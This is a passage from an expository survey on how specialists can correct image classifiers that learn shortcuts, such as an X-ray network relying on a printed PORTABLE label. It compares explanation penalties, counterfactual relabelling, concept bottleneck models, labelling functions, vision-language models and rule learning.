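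| Method | Role of the rules | What an edited rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| NeSyFOLD and its transformer version | replace the network's final layers | the labels, but not what the filters or units respond to |
| ERIC, CoReX | imitate the network | only the imitation |
| γILP | classify by means of clusters | the labels, if the edit can refer to the clusters |
| Sha and colleagues' system | classify by means of named and invented predicates | the labels |

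NeSyFOLD gives the specialist the most direct control over a trained network's features. Padalkar and colleagues suggest writing rules for new classes by hand, such as "sand and water" for a beach, if the network already has filters for both. But these edits change only the version with rules, so they have no effect if a hospital keeps using the original CNN because it is more accurate. For that case, Padalkar and colleagues propose that experts look for biases in the rules and change the training data, and that developers then retrain the network. Retraining can change what each filter responds to, so somebody would have to learn and name the rules again to see if the bias had gone.

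With γILP, a specialist would read and correct the final rule, "two objects with the same shape and different colours", but the system represents objects only by their clusters. To add "and two objects with the same shape and colour", someone would have to translate the phrase back into clusters, and Gao, Soldà and colleagues describe no way of doing so.

CoReX offers two kinds of correction. For the photographs of women and men, one rule relied on an artefact at the border of a picture. Finzel and colleagues added a constraint that forbade the artefact, much like those in mutual explanation, and Aleph found new rules that covered all the same images except the one with the artefact. They regard this as desirable, and the new rules surely describe women's faces better. But the network hadn't changed and still gave the picture the same label, so the new rules were less faithful to the network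 for that picture.

The other correction is to switch off the filter that responds to the artefact, as in the masking test. This changes the network itself, but it affects every image, and the filter may also respond to something useful, such as hair at the edge of a face. When only a few images are affected, Finzel and colleagues recommend first exploring the effect of a constraint in the surrogate. This can mislead. With the teapots, forbidding the spout and the handle would force Aleph to find new rules, but switching off the same filters in the network did not change its accuracy. Testing the network directly is a safer way to find out whether a correction has worked, for instance by cropping the border from the picture and checking whether the label changes.

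## Other ways to let specialists correct a classifier

Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. For patients too ill to leave their beds, the hospital uses a portable machine that prints the word PORTABLE in the corner of each image. The word appears in 96 of 100 training images with pneumonia and in 4 of 100 without pneumonia. A network that uses only the word is right 96% of the time, and it scores just as well on test images from the same hospital. But if the four groups (pneumonia or not, word or no word) count equally, its accuracy is 50%, because it misclassifies every image that shows pneumonia without the word or has the word without pneumonia.

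Real networks do pick up such text. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines one attention head in a chest X-ray transformer. An attention head sets how much weight each patch of the image gets. In 123 of 200 images, this head concentrated on a corner. On one X-ray, it put 0.346 of its weight on a single patch of printed text, 68 times what the patch would get if the weight were spread evenly, and almost none on the lungs. That alone doesn't prove the text changes the diagnosis, since a transformer has many heads. A radiologist could test this by covering the text and running the network again.

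### Adding labels

With an ordinary network, the radiologist sees each X-ray and its predicted label, and can correct labels or supply more images. This removes the shortcut only if the new images contradict it, as a healthy patient's portable X-ray does. A random batch of 100 images would contain about four such exceptions, and the other 96 would reinforce the shortcut.

In an experiment in *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025), physicians picked 100 chest X-rays, concentrating on pleural thickening, a condition of the lung's lining that the network often got wrong. Fine-tuning the network on the labels of these images alone left its AUROC unchanged at 0.613.

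Labels are more useful for correcting a classifier if someone also records which images contain the distracting feature. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) used tissue slides in which the hospital's scanner and stain were nearly enough to tell whether there was cancer. With 1,000 images, a network's average score over the four groups was 55.3%. Adjusting its last layer to give the groups equal weight raised the average to 71.9%. However, the radiologist can mark the images that contain the word PORTABLE only after noticing that the word matters.

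### Penalising wrong explanations

A heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that most affect the output, can reveal the fault because the corner lights up. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made such explanations correctable. A person marks the pixels that shouldn't matter, and training then minimises

error on the labels + λ × Σ (A × G)²

plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. A is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other. G is the gradient, meaning how strongly the output responds to a small change in that pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A pixel in the word PORTABLE with a gradient of 0.5 adds 0.25λ, while a lung pixel adds nothing.

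Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a gray patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The patches cut test accuracy from 96% to 55%, and the penalty restored it. On another artificial task, the network switched to the intended rule after they had marked about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some marked images.

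Researchers call it *explanatory interactive learning* when a person does this repeatedly. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) describes it as active learning in which the user can correct the explanation as well as the label. The physicians in Shi and colleagues' experiment corrected explanations by outlining the relevant regions on their 100 X-rays. Training that also penalised differences between the outlines and the heatmaps raised the AUROC from 0.613 to 0.675. The classifier was still poor. Its precision was 0.160, so about five in six of its positive findings were wrong. The AUROC was 0.620 when the physicians outlined only 50 images and 0.631 when they outlined 100 random ones.

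Drawing outlines takes specialists a lot of time, so *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines them with a training signal that needs no outlines. The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. Held-out images from the same hospital contain the same shortcut, so tuning the strength on them would lead to no penalty. Ross and colleagues suggest making the two parts of the formula roughly equal in size.

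The heatmap may also improve more than the network does. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) compares two ways of training with boxes that radiologists drew on chest X-rays. With training directly on the heatmap, 40% of the heatmap's intensity fell inside the boxes, compared with 26% for a method that left the heatmap out of the training goal. But the strongly highlighted area alone overlapped the boxes about equally well with both methods.

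#### Where, but not what

A heatmap can easily show that a classifier relies on the word PORTABLE because the word has its own place in the picture, but a misleading colour has no separate place. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes, to test such cases. In one class, every scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always gray in the training scenes but can be any colour in the test scenes.

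Showing an ordinary network which objects mattered improved its heatmaps but raised its accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The network had already been using the cube, but for the wrong reason. On a version with seven classes, the same correction raised accuracy more, from 84.5% to 89.3%.

Stammer and colleagues' own system first describes each object by its shape, size, colour and material, and a second network classifies the scene from these descriptions, so the penalty can apply to "gray" itself. With the true class rules as feedback, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. A single instruction never to use gray raised accuracy for the class with the gray cube from 53.0% to 83.5%. Yet accuracy over all three classes rose only to 83.3%, so the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83% on average. As with an edited clause, a correction that applies to every image can cause errors that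 nobody checks for. A program supplied all the feedback in these tests.

### Asking about altered pictures

Bender and colleagues use a generative model to alter a picture until the network's prediction changes, and a person judges whether the correct label has changed too. For example, if erasing the word PORTABLE changes the prediction from "pneumonia" to "healthy", a radiologist answers that the patient still has pneumonia. The altered picture is then added to the training images with that label. Bender and colleagues avoid heatmaps because these can't show that a network relies on an object's size or on something missing.

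This raised the score on the tissue slides from 55.3% to 78.7%. The best penalty method reached 81.3%, but it had perfect information about which hospital each slide came from. Pathologists tell growing egg follicles in rats from dormant ones by the layers of cells around the egg, but the network relied on the follicles' size. Relabelling altered pictures raised its score from 65.9% to 83.9%, while the penalty method reached 79.8%.

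The specialist needs neither a vocabulary nor knowledge of machine learning, which is an advantage. But people answered the questions only for simple pictures of squares. For the tissue slides, a second network trained on less misleading data replaced the specialist, and a hospital with such a network would have little need to correct the first one.

### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Suppose the second stage computes a pneumonia score of 3 × opacity + 1 × fluid − 2, and an X-ray has an opacity value of 0.9 and a fluid value of 0. The score is 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 67%. If a radiologist sees no opacity and changes the 0.9 to 0, the probability drops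 to 12%.

The word PORTABLE isn't on the list, so it can't affect the label directly. Koh and colleagues tested this protection by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background, then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and a bottleneck model 48.2%. The bottleneck helps because several species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to one background. But the model's high error rate suggests that the backgrounds still affected its concepts.

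They also simulated corrections to a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. Replacing the model's values for two of the concepts with radiologists' values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), correcting every wrong concept raised the AUROC by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for breast masses.

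Both experiments took the corrections from existing annotations. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 laypeople instead. In one task, identifying fraudulent emails, participants were right 76% of the time unaided, 81% with the model's label, and 83% with its concepts as well, whether or not they could edit them. Editing helped only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people used the feature. In the other task, telling two species of sparrow apart, the part of the model that predicts the species learned from 51 photographs, but the part that recognises the six concepts needed 28,470 annotated values.

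Changing a concept requires no retraining, which matters because products in clinical use may not learn from their users' feedback, according to *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (2026). But the change applies to one image, so the next patient with the same problem needs the same correction. Some systems allow lasting changes. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) lets an expert delete an unwanted concept before a second round of training. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), radiologists come close to writing rules by stating whether each concept has a strong, weak or no association with each disease.

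#### Information hidden in the concept scores

Concept bottleneck models are prone to *leakage*, in which graded scores carry unintended information. The opacity score might be 0.90 for ordinary X-rays with an opacity and 0.93 for those with PORTABLE in the corner, and the second stage could learn to use the difference. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that encodes a basketball team's name in the concept "young" because the name helps to predict that someone is male.

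Leakage can make a correct edit harmful. When a radiologist replaces 0.93 with 1, the edit removes hidden information that the second stage may have relied on. Koh and colleagues saw this in a model they had trained mostly for accurate grades, whose error rose slightly when they replaced its predicted concept values with the true ones.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a person corrects only some of the concepts. They trained bird classifiers on 80 different lists of 50 concepts, with an extra channel for information outside the list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In a version specially trained to do well once all 50 concepts were correct, 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful stage. Penalising such stages during training reduced this to 51.4%.

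The average harm was small. At the worst stage, the loss (a measure of how far the predictions are from the right answers) rose by 0.0054, and the new penalty reduced that rise to 0.0004. But a small average can include large errors on single images, which matters because a specialist corrects one image at a time. Harm was also more common when the list left out more of what distinguishes the species.

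Some researchers do not consider leakage a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that several models designed to let extra information through respond to corrections as well as stricter models do, or better. This is good for accuracy, but it also means that trying a few edits won't reveal the hidden information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) likewise notes that a model that responds badly to concept corrections has leakage, but one that responds well may have it too.

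### Handwritten labelling functions

In Snorkel, specialists write the labelling criteria themselves as short programs called *labelling functions*. One function might vote "pneumonia" if a detector finds an opacity, and another might vote "healthy" if the written report contains "lungs clear". Each function can also abstain. A statistical model then combines the votes into a probability.

Suppose three functions are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, make independent mistakes, and the two classes are equally common. The weight of each vote is then the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. If the first function votes "healthy" and the other two vote "pneumonia", the log-odds of pneumonia are 0.85 + 0.41 − 2.20 = −0.94, or a probability of 28%, so the combined label is "healthy" even though two of the three functions voted "pneumonia".

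A radiologist who finds a function that depends on the word PORTABLE can delete it, and it won't come back, because only people write the functions. But developers often then train a network on the labels the functions produce. The network's input is the whole X-ray, including the corner where the word appears, so it can learn the shortcut again if the labels correlate with the word.

Wang and colleagues' more practical objection is that the functions must be written in Python or Snorkel's own notation, and few specialists can program. RAPID was meant to remove this obstacle by learning the rules from labels. However, its lead on the birds came from edits based on the researchers' own handwritten rules, so good handwritten criteria are evidently valuable if a specialist can supply them.

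### Vision-language models

A specialist can give a vision-language model written criteria, such as "diagnose pneumonia only if there is an opacity in the lung, and ignore any printed text". This is the easiest correction to make, but nothing forces the model to follow the criteria. The printed text is still in the image and could still affect the answer, and the model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it.

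*NeRD* (2026) tests a more specific correction on photographs of skin lesions. The model writes a description of the lesion's features, then a diagnosis. In the 73 cases where both the diagnosis and at least one statement in the description were wrong, the researchers corrected the wrong statements, an average of 2.26 per case, and had the model diagnose the lesion again. Overall accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%.

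These percentages fit a test set of 395 images, which would mean the corrections fixed 20 of the 73 wrong diagnoses. The other 53 stayed wrong even with the right description. Either the listed features weren't enough for a diagnosis or the model didn't base its diagnosis on them. The test also assumed that somebody already knew which diagnoses were wrong, so the corrections couldn't turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. The corrections didn't change the model itself, so it can make the same mistake with the next patient.

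The model can also write rules for a separate program to apply, as in the vision-language programs described earlier. A specialist can edit these rules just as they can edit RAPID's, and the program will apply the edited versions. But the program still relies on the same model to determine whether each X-ray shows an opacity, and the word PORTABLE could affect that result.

### Comparison with ILP

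In an ILP system, the outcome depends on where the fault is. If the extractor doesn't record printed text, the learner can't use it in a clause. If the extractor does record it, the learner may well produce the clause "has printed text", which any radiologist would immediately reject. But if the opacity detector has learned to respond to PORTABLE, a radiologist can't detect the fault from the clause "has an opacity", as with the extractor errors described earlier.

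| Approach | What the specialist sees | What they can change | Labels and annotations | Is a correction sure to hold? | Results on specialist images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| network with more labels | images and predicted labels | labels | one label per image | no | pleural thickening: AUROC 0.613 before and after |
| penalised explanations | heatmaps | which regions should count | outlines, for example on 100 images | no, the penalty only discourages the fault | pleural thickening: AUROC 0.613 to 0.675 |
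| altered pictures | an image and its altered version | the label of the altered version | one answer per pair | no | tissue slides: 55.3% to 78.7%, simulated answers |
| concept bottleneck | concept scores and the label | concept values, sometimes the list of concepts | concept values for many images | only for that image | knee X-rays: error of over 0.4 grades to about 0.3 |
| labelling functions | short programs | the programs | few or no labels, but programming skill | yes, but not in a network trained on the output | no comparable figure |
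| vision-language model | a written description | the criteria or the description | none to change the text | only for that case, and the model may ignore it | skin lesions: 80.8% to 85.8% |
| ILP (RAPID, HEPHA) | clauses and facts | labels and clauses | 12 to 39 labels, plus those behind the extractor | yes for a locked clause, though others can override it | glaucoma 85%, birds 86%, simulated edits |

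Readers can't use the last column to rank the approaches, because the tasks and measures differ and most of the corrections came from programs or existing annotations. The column on whether a correction holds is more informative. ILP and labelling functions are the only approaches that let a specialist state a change once and then find it word for word in the classifier.

### The case for deep learning and the reply to it

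A deep network can use features that nobody has named. An experienced pathologist may recognise a tumour by a texture they couldn't describe, and a network can learn that texture from labelled slides. A rule learner can use it only if somebody first defines a predicate for the texture and finds a way to detect it. The network can also combine many weak signs and use their exact strength, which yes-or-no facts don't record.

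Koh and colleagues' results show that restricting a model to a fixed vocabulary can make it less accurate. On ordinary bird photographs, their standard network misclassified 17.5% of the images. Two bottleneck models that learned the concepts separately from the species misclassified 24.0% and 24.3%. A third, which could adjust its concepts to help predict the species, misclassified 19.9%, perhaps because some extra information leaked through the concepts. Consistent with this, RAPID was less accurate than the fine-tuned networks on occupations and traffic scenes.

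On the knee X-rays, however, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the standard network, and one matched it with only about a quarter of the training data. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the vocabulary contained nearly everything relevant to it. Defenders of deep learning can fairly answer that many diagnoses have no such checklist. They can add that networks are correctable too, and that pathologists would find it easier to judge altered pictures than to edit clauses.

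Bruckert and colleagues, who advocate rules, acknowledge that modern machine learning exceeds human performance in many cases and that image-based fields such as tissue diagnosis could benefit from it. They reply that a very accurate classifier may still be biased, in addition to their earlier point that physicians can't correct what they can't understand. A network's lead in accuracy may come partly from features nobody has named, such as the scanner, the stain or the word in the corner of the image, and testing on images from the same hospital won't reveal this.

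Bender and colleagues also classified their tissue slides with UNI, a large pretrained pathology model, which still relied partly on the hospital. Its fixed features scored 70.6%, well above the 55.3% of the network trained from scratch, and relabelled pictures raised the score to 75.2%.

Ross and colleagues retell a case that supports the use of rules. A model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of returning to hospital. This was true in the data because patients with asthma had received better care, but using the model to set priorities would have endangered them. Any doctor who read the rule "asthma lowers the risk" would object to it, but would not suspect a problem from a list of predictions that looked correct.

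The reply is strongest for faults that the vocabulary can express and weaker for faults inside the extractor, which is usually a deep network too. Named features alone also don't prevent shortcuts. Stammer and colleagues' system worked from named attributes, but before any correction it scored 98.6% on scenes with the misleading colours and materials and 81.7% on scenes without them.

A hospital could run both a network and a set of rules on the same X-rays and send the ones they disagree on to a radiologist. If the network depends on the word PORTABLE and the opacity detector doesn't, these will include many portable X-rays with clear lungs, and the radiologist has a good chance of noticing what they have in common.
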